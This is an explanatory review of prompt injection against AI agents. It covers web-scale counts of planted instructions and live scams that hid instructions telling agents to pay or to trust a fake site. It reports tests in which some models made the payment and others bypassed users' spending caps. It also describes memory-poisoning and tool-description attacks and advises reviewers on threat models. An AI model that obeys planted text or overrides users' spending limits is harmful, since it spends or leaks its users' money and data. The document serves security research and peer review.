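Anthropic and Manifold disagree about how serious the flaw is. In May, Anthropic had limited other extensions to the fixed tasks, so that they could no longer send Claude arbitrary requests. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) reports that Anthropic closed both of Manifold's reports as resolved, while the researchers objected that the change did not restrict who could send the remaining requests. Manifold found the relevant code unchanged eight releases later. Anthropic can fairly point to the approval box as a safeguard, but few of the paid testers in its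 own study refused a dangerous request.

### Planted instructions on the public web

Product demonstrations can't show whether anyone outside a research team plants instructions for AI systems. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, April 2026) reports one of the first large counts of such instructions. It searched about half of the October 2025 archive of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. The sample covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

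A program looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and found 27,860 matches. Many came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted the matches, judging similar ones in groups and doubtful ones individually. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

An agent's chance of encountering an injection could be higher or lower than that. Agents don't visit pages at random, and the researchers found fewer injections on the most popular sites. But an attacker can push a malicious page up the search results. The researchers also call their count a lower bound, because they would have missed injections in images, in other languages, behind logins or in unfamiliar wording.

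They then added 3,312 injections from two search engines for internet-connected computers, and sorted all 15,387 by aim. Some had more than one.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Keep personal or copyrighted material from AI systems | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI bot | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
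| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Most of the disruptive injections are instructions to output nonsense, such as a string of random numbers. Another 157 are attempts to run destructive commands. Data theft, a common goal in attack papers, accounts for fewer than one in a thousand.

The people behind these injections also differ from the usual attacker in a paper. In the Common Crawl sample, the site's own operators wrote about 81% of the injections, and users posting comments or similar material wrote only 1.8%. Many of the operators seem to be defending their content against companies whose programs collect it for AI. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, where strangers' comments are much more common, so the 1.8% probably understates how often outsiders plant text on other people's sites.

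The study doesn't show whether the injections worked on current agents. The researchers took 100 distinct injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. They gave the models each page in four formats. Small open models followed the planted instruction in 4.2% of runs, and commercial models of undisclosed size did so in five of 800 runs (0.6%). The models had no tools to misuse, and following an instruction often meant doing something harmless, such as answering in German.

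The success rate also depended on how the software prepared the page. Across all models, the injections worked 3.9% of the time when the model received only plain text and 1.1% when it received the page's code, which can reveal that the injected text was hidden from human readers. About a fifth of the runs with page code failed, mostly because the page was too long for the model, so part of the difference doesn't reflect resistance to the injections.

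Google ran a similar search on several months of Common Crawl, which archives two to three billion pages a month. Its researchers searched for typical phrases, had Gemini judge the matches, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to influence search results, requests for AI systems to go away, and a few attempts to steal data or delete files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

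Google doesn't give the page counts behind that percentage. A rise from 25 malicious pages to 33 could easily be chance, unlike a rise from 2,500 to 3,300. The monthly archives also vary in size, and the post doesn't mention a correction for this. Both studies searched Common Crawl for similar phrases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate data.

Searching for phrases also makes it hard to exclude harmless text. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, begins its report on web injections by telling AI agents not to follow the commands quoted below. Like an injection, this is an instruction to a machine placed in a web page, but its purpose is to protect the reader's agent.

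### Plain wording and careful delivery

About 99% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found tell the model in plain language to abandon its task and do something else, and 54 templates account for 95% of the total. Google also found few advanced attacks, and noted that attackers weren't even reusing the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. These attackers are more like Apruzzese and colleagues' phishers than like attackers who compute their text.

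The search method exaggerates this result. A program that looks for phrases like those in published attacks will find people who use such phrases, but will miss strings of meaningless characters computed from a model's internals. Plain wording doesn't prove that an attacker did no optimising, since the black-box search that Hofer and colleagues tested also produced ordinary prose. The heavy reuse of templates is better evidence that most of these people copied a text and didn't optimise it further.

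Attackers who have made more effort have put much of it into getting their instructions in front of agents. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, describes two live campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. In one, a fake software documentation page told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. In the other, a site with a misspelt address posed as DeBank, a cryptocurrency tracking service, and told agents to treat it as the authoritative site. Both campaigns used tricks to rise in search results and hid their instructions from human readers.

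These attackers considered how to get an agent to read the page, whereas many papers assume that it will. They also seem to have considered the agent's permissions. A Zscaler researcher told SC Media that the small price may be deliberate, because it could stay within an agent's spending limit and avoid fraud alerts.

Zscaler built its own agent, with web access and a way to pay, and tested it on the two sites with 26 models. Four of the models made the payment. The fake DeBank site fooled two, but it fooled none when they also had the real site for comparison. Four in 26 isn't an estimate of how many agents in use would pay, because some models have far more users than others and many agents can't make payments.

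The scam's appeal is also limited because each hijacked payment is only $3, so an attacker needs 1,000 of them to take in $3,000. That could still be worthwhile for someone who, like this attacker, has already built the page to cheat human programmers. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are now developing tools for such attacks, which would lower the cost further.

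### Documented losses

A well-documented loss needs an identifiable victim, some measure of the harm, and evidence that planted instructions caused it. None of the cases above meets this standard. Researchers carried out the penetration tests and the attacks on Copilot, Gemini, Bunq and Claude for Chrome, and the web studies counted attempts rather than losses. Losses may have occurred elsewhere, but the best-known demonstrations aren't evidence that criminals are already succeeding.

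The fake licence key comes closest. SC Media reports that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the page requested. The money might have come from human victims, an unrelated scam or the attacker's other accounts. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, nevertheless lists "financial losses" as a result of the two campaigns. The summary is labelled as AI-generated. Anyone counting entries in the database would record a loss that the wallet evidence doesn't establish.

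Other stories about AI and stolen money describe different crimes:

- Ubergizmo's *Single-Prompt Cyberattack* (2026) reports that criminals used autonomous AI tools to steal hundreds of thousands of card details from payment platforms. The AI was the thief's tool, not the victim's hijacked assistant.
- Pogorelec (2026), in *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords*, describes a supposed trading agent that installs ordinary password-stealing malware. The victim has no real agent to attack.
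- PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) covers tests at Cornell Tech and Yale, in which nine of ten leading models bypassed users' policies and lifted their spending caps. The result is a warning about payment agents, but it came from researchers, not thieves.

The shortage of confirmed losses has at least three possible explanations. Few attackers may have tried anything harmful, as the web studies suggest. Attempts may mostly fail. Or attacks may succeed without anyone tracing the damage to them, which is easy to imagine given ShadowLeak and the gaps in agents' logs. Better logs would help investigators distinguish the last explanation from the other two by showing what an agent had read before it acted.

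### What researchers expected

In spring 2025, Matthew Jagielski informally polled fellow researchers at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, on the worst outcome of prompt injection they expected that year. *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll* (Jagielski, 2025) lists 22 participants, who mostly worked on security and privacy. Many gave more than one answer.

About a dozen people expected an injected coding agent to write malicious code, and about as many expected attackers to steal private data. Five expected attackers to widely influence people's opinions or purchases, three expected financial losses, and one mentioned self-driving cars. Five thought that prompt injection wouldn't be that bad in 2025.

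EchoLeak and some of the Gemini attacks used techniques that matched the prediction about data theft, but they were only demonstrations. The prediction about influence has more support from the web. In an archive collected mostly in October 2025 or earlier, attempts to promote a product, person or source outnumbered attempts to steal data by more than 100 to one. This harm is hard to measure, as Jagielski's respondents had pointed out, and the web studies count attempts without showing whether anyone bought or believed anything as a result.

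Two of the sceptics made checkable forecasts. Juliette Pluto of Google DeepMind predicted that no indirect injection in the wild would make the news in two major publications. Yiming Zhang of Carnegie Mellon University guessed that the damage would be less than $10 million by the end of 2025. None of the 2025 cases above contradicts either forecast. EchoLeak and the Gemini attacks got press coverage, but they weren't attacks in the wild. Zhang's figure is harder to confirm, because any total would leave out losses that nobody had linked to an injection.

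Some of the sceptics' reasons have held up better than others. One was that attackers would have easier ways to reach their goals. Javier Rando of ETH Zurich added that injections are slow and give the attacker little sign of success. The fake trading agent fits the argument about easier methods, since its makers used the popularity of AI agents to spread ordinary malware. So does the licence-key scam, which targeted human programmers as well as their agents. But both show criminals adapting old methods to a new audience, and adding a few hidden lines to an existing scam page takes very little effort.

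Another reason was that people wouldn't trust models with enough in 2025 for an injection to do much harm. That forecast covered only 2025 and is a poor guide to 2026. Many programmers no longer approve each action an agent takes, and people connect agents to their email, bank accounts and cryptocurrency. So attackers have more to gain than they did when the sceptics answered, even if the models have become harder to fool.

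The sceptics also expected models' own mistakes to do more harm than attackers. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) describes a trading bot that sent someone $250,000 when it should have sent a small tip. That loss is larger than any documented in the injection cases above. The comparison favours the sceptics partly because an owner can see at once that $250,000 is missing, while someone whose assistant has copied a file to a stranger may never find out.

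## How authors can justify a threat model and reviewers can judge it

Attack papers can rarely cite a real victim, so their authors have to justify their threat models in other ways. Peer reviewers then have to judge whether the assumed attacker is plausible and whether the experiments support the claims.

### What reviewers have asked for

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, publishes meta-reviews with accepted papers. A meta-review summarizes the reviews and gives the reasons for acceptance and any noteworthy concerns, and the authors can reply. Four meta-reviews from 2025 and 2026 are for papers on attacks against language models and agents.

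In two of them, the reviewers wanted a stronger attacker. *DataSentinel* (2025) proposes a detector for planted instructions. It improves on a scheme that gives a language model the suspicious text along with a secret instruction that has a known answer. If the model doesn't return the answer, the text has probably hijacked it. The reviewers worried that as models get better at following instructions, an attacker could get the model to both return the known answer and obey the planted text. This is a sound objection to a claim of robustness.

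*When AI Meets the Web* (2025) measured the risk of prompt injection in ready-made AI chatbots on more than 10,000 websites. The reviewers praised its scale but suggested trying more powerful, adaptive attacks in future work. That would be useful, but the study's main finding doesn't depend on it, because a website where simple attacks already work is vulnerable whether or not stronger ones are tested.

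The third paper, *Fun-tuning* (2025), concerns companies that let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples. It found that the error score reported during this training shows roughly how likely the model is to produce a given output. An attacker can use this score to improve an injection against a model whose parameters are secret. The paper justifies its attacker's access well, because the score comes from a feature that companies offer to customers. In reply to the reviewers' concern, the authors encouraged others to study whether the attack is feasible on other services.

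The fourth, *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025), tested agents on "dark patterns", design tricks such as hiding the button that refuses a subscription. The reviewers objected that the paper had no human baseline. If people fall for the tricks about as often as agents do, the result is less worrying. The authors agreed but left the comparison to future work, saying that earlier studies of people used different designs and that a fair test would need a representative sample of participants who didn't suspect a trick. A human baseline would help show how much additional harm agents cause, but the lack of one doesn't make the attacker any less realistic.

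These four papers can't show how often reviewers object to unrealistic attackers, because a paper rejected for that reason gets no published meta-review. Conferences that review papers in public could provide better evidence, but their records have gaps too. ICLR (2025), a machine-learning conference, reverted its reviews in November 2025 after learning of a flaw that could reveal anonymous reviewers' names. Its record for that year may therefore omit some of the discussion between reviewers and authors.

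*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier tests of web-browsing agents for using unrealistic scenarios, giving the attacker too much power or looking only at single steps. The complaint about power is convincing when the assumed access makes the attack unnecessary. For example, someone who controls the payment form on a shop's website can collect card numbers without hijacking anyone's agent.

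Sunil and colleagues make a similar complaint about *AgentPoison*, which they say assumes direct access to the system. In this attack, the attacker plants harmful examples in an agent's memory or in the documents it searches. The agent is likely to retrieve them when a request contains a special trigger phrase, and it behaves normally otherwise. The paper also has to explain how the trigger gets into a request, since an innocent user has no reason to type it. The attacker might, for example, publish a template that people copy. If the attacker types the trigger, the paper has to explain who else is harmed.

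### What conferences ask of authors

NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, has authors complete a checklist that includes a question about limitations. In its guidelines, it asks them to state any strong assumptions and explain how these might fail in practice and how well the results would hold up if they did. It also says it will instruct reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations.

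*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), which introduced MINJA, states in its completed checklist that the attack needs either a memory shared by several users, or separate memories and an attacker who can pass as another user. A reviewer can then ask which products share memory between users, and how hard it is to impersonate a user in those that don't.

The NeurIPS guidelines are too general to ensure every author gives such an answer. Their examples of assumptions are mostly statistical, such as data without noise, so an author could list several without saying who the attacker is. The meta-review form at the security conference has no heading for the threat model, so the topic comes up only if a reviewer raises it.

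### How often papers fall short

In 2022, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* listed inappropriate threat models and laboratory-only evaluation as common faults in security research that uses machine learning. That list predates today's language models. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) gives a new list of nine pitfalls. Its reviewers looked for them in all 72 papers on language models and security that eight leading conferences published in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers assessed each paper independently, then compared their judgements.

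All 72 papers had at least one pitfall, and authors discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls found in their papers. These figures don't show that every paper had an unrealistic attacker, because none of the nine pitfalls is about what an attacker can reach, and roughly half the papers use language models for security work, such as finding bugs, rather than study attacks on them. Some pitfalls are also hard to avoid, and the count includes cases that the reviewers judged likely but couldn't confirm.

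Two of the pitfalls affect how far an attack result applies. Evertz and colleagues call one the surrogate fallacy, in which researchers test one model and draw conclusions about others without checking them. It affected at least part of 34 papers (47.2%), and only five of those discussed it. For example, researchers commit the fallacy if they develop an attack text on a small open model and conclude that commercial agents are vulnerable without testing them. Hofer and colleagues avoided this by testing their texts on GPT-5, where the texts almost never worked. Attackers can reasonably practise on a substitute, so a threat model can include this, but researchers must then test the result on the real target.

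The other pitfall is model ambiguity, where a paper doesn't identify the exact model it tested. Fifty-three papers had this problem throughout and nine more had it in part, and none of them discussed it. To show why this matters, Evertz and colleagues gave several versions of OpenAI's models a secret key and tried 1,000 times to extract it from each. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.63% of attempts and another in 16.11%. The rate for three versions of GPT-4o ranged from 0.10% to 1.01%.

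Open models vary as well, because people often run compressed copies that store each parameter less precisely. Two compressed copies of CodeLlama 7B, from different sources but with the same nominal precision, revealed the key in 14.29% and 63.27% of attempts. The uncompressed copies revealed it in 18.21% and 19.39%. These percentages won't apply to current models because the ones tested are old, but they show that copies of a model with the same name can give very different results.

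Version differences can also affect a defence or a judge that runs on a language model. In a test of hate-speech detection, one version of GPT-4 found 82% of the hateful posts and another found 41%. An author who writes only that "GPT-4" judged the attacks has left out the version, which could change the measured success rate.

*From Models to Services* (2026) reviews 120 studies of the security of models that companies offer as online services. It found that researchers had tested attacks on real services more than twice as often as they had tested defences on them. Most defences ran only on open-weight models that the researchers controlled. Of 20 defences with the same security goal, five had a full test against adaptive attacks, seven had a partial one and eight had none. Reviewers may therefore need to scrutinise defence papers at least as closely as attack papers.

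Only seven of the 120 studies covered more than one layer of the system. Some attackers had received very little attention, such as a provider that gives customers a different model from the one it advertised. Reviewers can't correct such gaps by judging one paper at a time, since each paper may describe its own attacker well.

### What a paper should report

Some researchers who favour live tests propose that every report of an attack on an agent should specify the exact model, harness and versions, who can start the agent, what input it receives, which credentials it has, and which limits were in force. They also want reports to describe the observed effect, rather than the worst imaginable one, and the failed attempts.

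That list covers the system and the experiment well but covers the attacker's choices less fully. The table adds the claim, the scoring, the resources the attacker needs and the attacker's alternatives. The right-hand column contains invented entries for an attack on the office worker's email assistant.

| What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A stranger can steal a profit forecast from users of this assistant |
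| Attacker's access | Knows the worker's email address and can practise on a copy of the product |
| Model, harness and versions | Exact model version, product release and test dates |
| Who can start the agent | Only the worker, when she asks for a summary |
| What the agent sees | Full text of the messages its search returns, labelled as outside content |
| Credentials and their scope | Reads the whole mailbox and sends mail to any address |
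| Limits in force | Spam filter on, no approval needed to send |
| Attempts and scoring | One email in each run, and success means that the correct forecast arrives |
| Observed effect | The forecast arrived in 2 of 400 runs |
| Failed attempts | The search missed most of the messages, and the model ignored most of the others |
| Attacker's cost | Three days of work and one subscription |
| Alternatives | Stealing the worker's password, or asking her for the forecast under a false name |

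The researchers who proposed the original list also want papers to publish the exact attack text. This lets others check the result but also gives attackers something to copy. Authors can show the text to reviewers and the affected company first, then publish it once a fix is in place.

An account of failed attempts matters because an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to security. *Log-To-Leak* (2026) tested whether instructions in a tool's description would get agents to make an extra call to a logging tool. GPT-5 failed on two of the five tool servers because of compatibility problems, so the agent never reached the attack. Success rates alone would have made GPT-5 seem more resistant on those servers than the test had shown.

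The entry on attempts and scoring should say how many times the researchers repeated each test and who judged the results. *STAC* (2025), which studies chains of tool calls that are harmless one by one but dangerous together, reports that it ran each test once and that its judge was a language model from the same family as the models that designed the attacks. It warns readers not to make much of small differences between defences. With 483 cases, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points either way, which doesn't include the models' randomness from run to run.

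Scoring should also include harm that falls short of the attacker's full goal. *JevBreak* (2026) studies models that choose from a fixed list of answers. Some systems accept a model's confident answers automatically and send the rest to a person. For these systems, *JevBreak* recommends counting both the wrong answers accepted automatically and the extra work that attacks create for human reviewers. An attack on a support desk still does harm if it causes no wrongful refunds but forces staff to check thousands of suspicious requests by hand.

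A single success rate can also hide how little variety there was among the attacks. *The Devil is in the Context* proposes nine questions about each injection in a test:

- Does the system treat the source of the text as trusted?
- Is the attack in one piece or spread over several?
- Can the user see the text?
- Could a person understand it without decoding it?
- Does it take effect only under some condition?
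- Is it meant to change the agent itself, for example through its memory?
- Is it related to the topic of the user's request?
- Does it change which tools the agent uses, or only what the agent writes?
- Does it let the user's original task finish?

Each question has two possible answers, so the 36 pairs of questions give 144 combinations of answers. Nine benchmarks together leave about 19 of these combinations (13%) untested. The untested ones may matter a great deal to a particular product. For example, an email assistant with long-term memory needs tests of attacks meant to change what it does weeks later, while a tool that summarises one document at a time doesn't.

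The answers can also show that a test contains only attacks the defence is suited to catch. One of the paper's examples is an instruction hidden in an invoice that applies only if the user asks to pay that invoice. A defence like MELON, which runs the model a second time with a dummy request and looks for matching tool calls, could miss this. The dummy request wouldn't mention payment, so the instruction would stay inactive in the second run and produce no matching call. A test that includes only unconditional injections wouldn't reveal this problem.

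### What a 5% success rate means for one email assistant

The office worker's assistant shows how much the unmeasured links in an attack can change the result. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a stranger's email has reached her mailbox and that the correct forecast, once sent, is what the attacker wants. Each chance below assumes that the previous steps have succeeded:

- The assistant reads the email: 0.3.
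- The model obeys it: 0.05.
- The tools permit the action: 0.5.
- No filter, rule or user blocks it: 0.6.

The chance that the whole attack succeeds is

0.3 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.0045, or 0.45%.

If a tester pastes the email into the model's input, supplies a working send tool and turns off the protections, the test measures only how often the model obeys. The result is 5%, about 11 times the attack's true success rate against this system. The 5% can be a good measurement, and it is misleading only if the author presents it as the chance that the worker loses her forecast.

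The gap isn't always in that direction. The next table changes some of the conditions but keeps the rest of the example the same.

| Situation | Read | Obeyed | Permitted | Unblocked | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.45% |
| Pushier wording that filters catch more easily | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3% |
| A channel that the assistant always reads | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.5% |
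| The same channel, with the text labelled as the owner's | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 15% |

With the pushier wording, a test of obedience alone would give 20%, four times the original figure, even though the whole attack is less likely to work. An author who picked the text with the highest obedience rate would pick the worse attack. Abdelnabi and colleagues found this kind of trade-off in their email contest.

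In the last row, the whole attack succeeds three times as often as the original 5% test would suggest. The harness presents the stranger's text as the owner's, much as OpenClaw did with group messages. A test that gave the model the same text as an ordinary email would understate the danger. A test of obedience is therefore an upper bound only if the real system presents the text in the same way, or in a way that makes the model less likely to obey it.

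How much retries help the attacker depends on why earlier attempts failed. Suppose "permitted: 0.5" means that half of these assistants have a suitable tool and half don't. Sending more emails doesn't help against an assistant without the tool. Against an assistant with the tool, each email succeeds 0.9% of the time, so 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 60% of the time. The average across all the assistants is therefore about 30%. Applying the retry formula to the average success rate per email, 0.45%, would give 36% after 100 emails and nearly 99% after 1,000, although the attacker can never succeed against more than half of the assistants.

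Even careful estimates for each link can vary widely. If the model obeyed in five of 100 runs, its true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. If each of the four original numbers could be half or double its stated value, capped at 100%, the success rate for the whole attack would range from about 0.03% to 6%. An author who has measured only one link should give a range like this or leave out the combined figure. Running the complete attack repeatedly avoids the multiplication, but measuring a low success rate takes many runs. If the true rate is 0.45%, there is about a 64% chance of seeing no successes in 100 runs.

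### Rewriting an overstated claim

Suppose the authors of the 5% test write this in their abstract:

> Strangers can steal confidential data from AI email assistants, with a success rate of 5%.

The experiment covered one model, and no stranger sent an email. The tester supplied the tool and turned off the protections, and the test counted the model's attempts to send the forecast. A version that matches the evidence would be:

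> In 5 of 100 runs, one version of the model tried to send a confidential forecast to an outside address after reading a planted message. The test put the message directly into the model's input, gave the model a working send tool and had no filter or approval step. It didn't measure how often an assistant would find the message in a full mailbox.

The second version is longer and less exciting, but a company can compare it with its own product. If the company's assistant asks for approval before sending mail, the company knows the figure doesn't include that step.

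The authors could keep the word "steal" if they ran the complete attack and the forecast arrived, and the plural "assistants" if they tested several products. They may not need either experiment if the paper is about a defence that supposedly reduces obedience to nearly zero, because five successes in 100 already count against that defence.

*Log-To-Leak* limits its claims in much the same way. It states that a user or someone setting up the agent must first connect the agent to the attacker's tool server. It also lists controls that could change the result, including a check before installation, a list of approved tools, and confirmation of each call. It tested two real products, Cursor and Claude Desktop, but says it used only one configuration of each. A reviewer can still ask how often people install unknown tool servers, but can't fairly say that the assumption was hidden.

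### Which objections are sound

The fact that nobody has yet seen an attack in the wild is a poor reason to reject a paper about it. Researchers found EchoLeak and Microsoft fixed it without any known attack on a customer, which is the best outcome such research can have. Requiring a victim first would have delayed the paper until it was too late to help. The public record of attacks is also incomplete. The objection is sound when a paper claims that criminals already use the attack. Reviewers can also fairly ask who would want to use an attack and what they would gain.

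A reviewer's objection that the attacker has an easier option is much better if it names the option. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) examines an attack on a healthcare detection model and argues that it would require help from technical staff, such as the IT department. An attacker with that help could bypass the model. A paper proposing such an attack would have to show that fooling the model is safer or cheaper than bypassing it with the insider's help, or describe the work as a study of the model's weaknesses.

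Reviewers often object that the attacker knows too much. Authors can sometimes settle this with another experiment. Hofer and colleagues tested whether knowing the user's exact task helps the attacker and found that it made little difference. If the success rate had collapsed without it, the objection would have been right, and the authors would have had to explain how an outsider could learn the task. When a fact is in a product's public documentation, reviewers should accept a reference to it as sufficient justification.

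Reviewers also commonly object that ordinary protections would stop the attack. If the paper claims that users of a product are in danger, a reviewer can reasonably ask the authors to repeat the attack with the default protections on. If it claims only that a model follows planted text, the protections around the model don't affect the result. A defence from another paper supports the objection only if the product uses it and somebody has tested it against an attacker who knows about it.

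If an attack needs an unsafe setting, how realistic its threat model is depends on how many people use that setting. For GitLost, a reviewer could ask for a survey of public configurations, or for a narrower claim about organisations whose agents can read private repositories and reply in public. The reviewer would be wrong to reject the attack as just a configuration error if the setting is popular or the product encourages people to choose it.

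Reviewers can reasonably ask for tests on newer models when a paper makes claims about current agents. *JevBreak* recommends testing the exact task, model version and surrounding software in use, and repeating the test after updates. But companies release models faster than conferences review papers, so requiring authors to always test the latest model would make publishing almost impossible. A result reported with its date and model version is still useful if the title and abstract don't extend it to every agent.

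Two other objections, that the attack is too simple and that its success rate is too low, have little to do with realism. A conference may want technical novelty, but a simple attack is usually more dangerous because more people can carry it out, and most of the injections found on the public web were simple. Emails are so cheap to send that even a 0.45% success rate may be worth an attacker's effort, so the reviewer should ask about the attack's cost and the value of the stolen data before dismissing the rate.

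Even a sound objection doesn't always call for a new experiment. A live test may take weeks, and a human baseline like the one missing from the dark-patterns study may be a separate research project. Reviewers can instead ask the authors to narrow the claim and say in the abstract what evidence is missing. They should also follow NeurIPS's rule against penalizing honesty about limitations. If a paper loses marks for admitting that its attacker needs write access to memory, while a similar paper is accepted without mentioning it, the next authors will have good reason to leave the assumption out.
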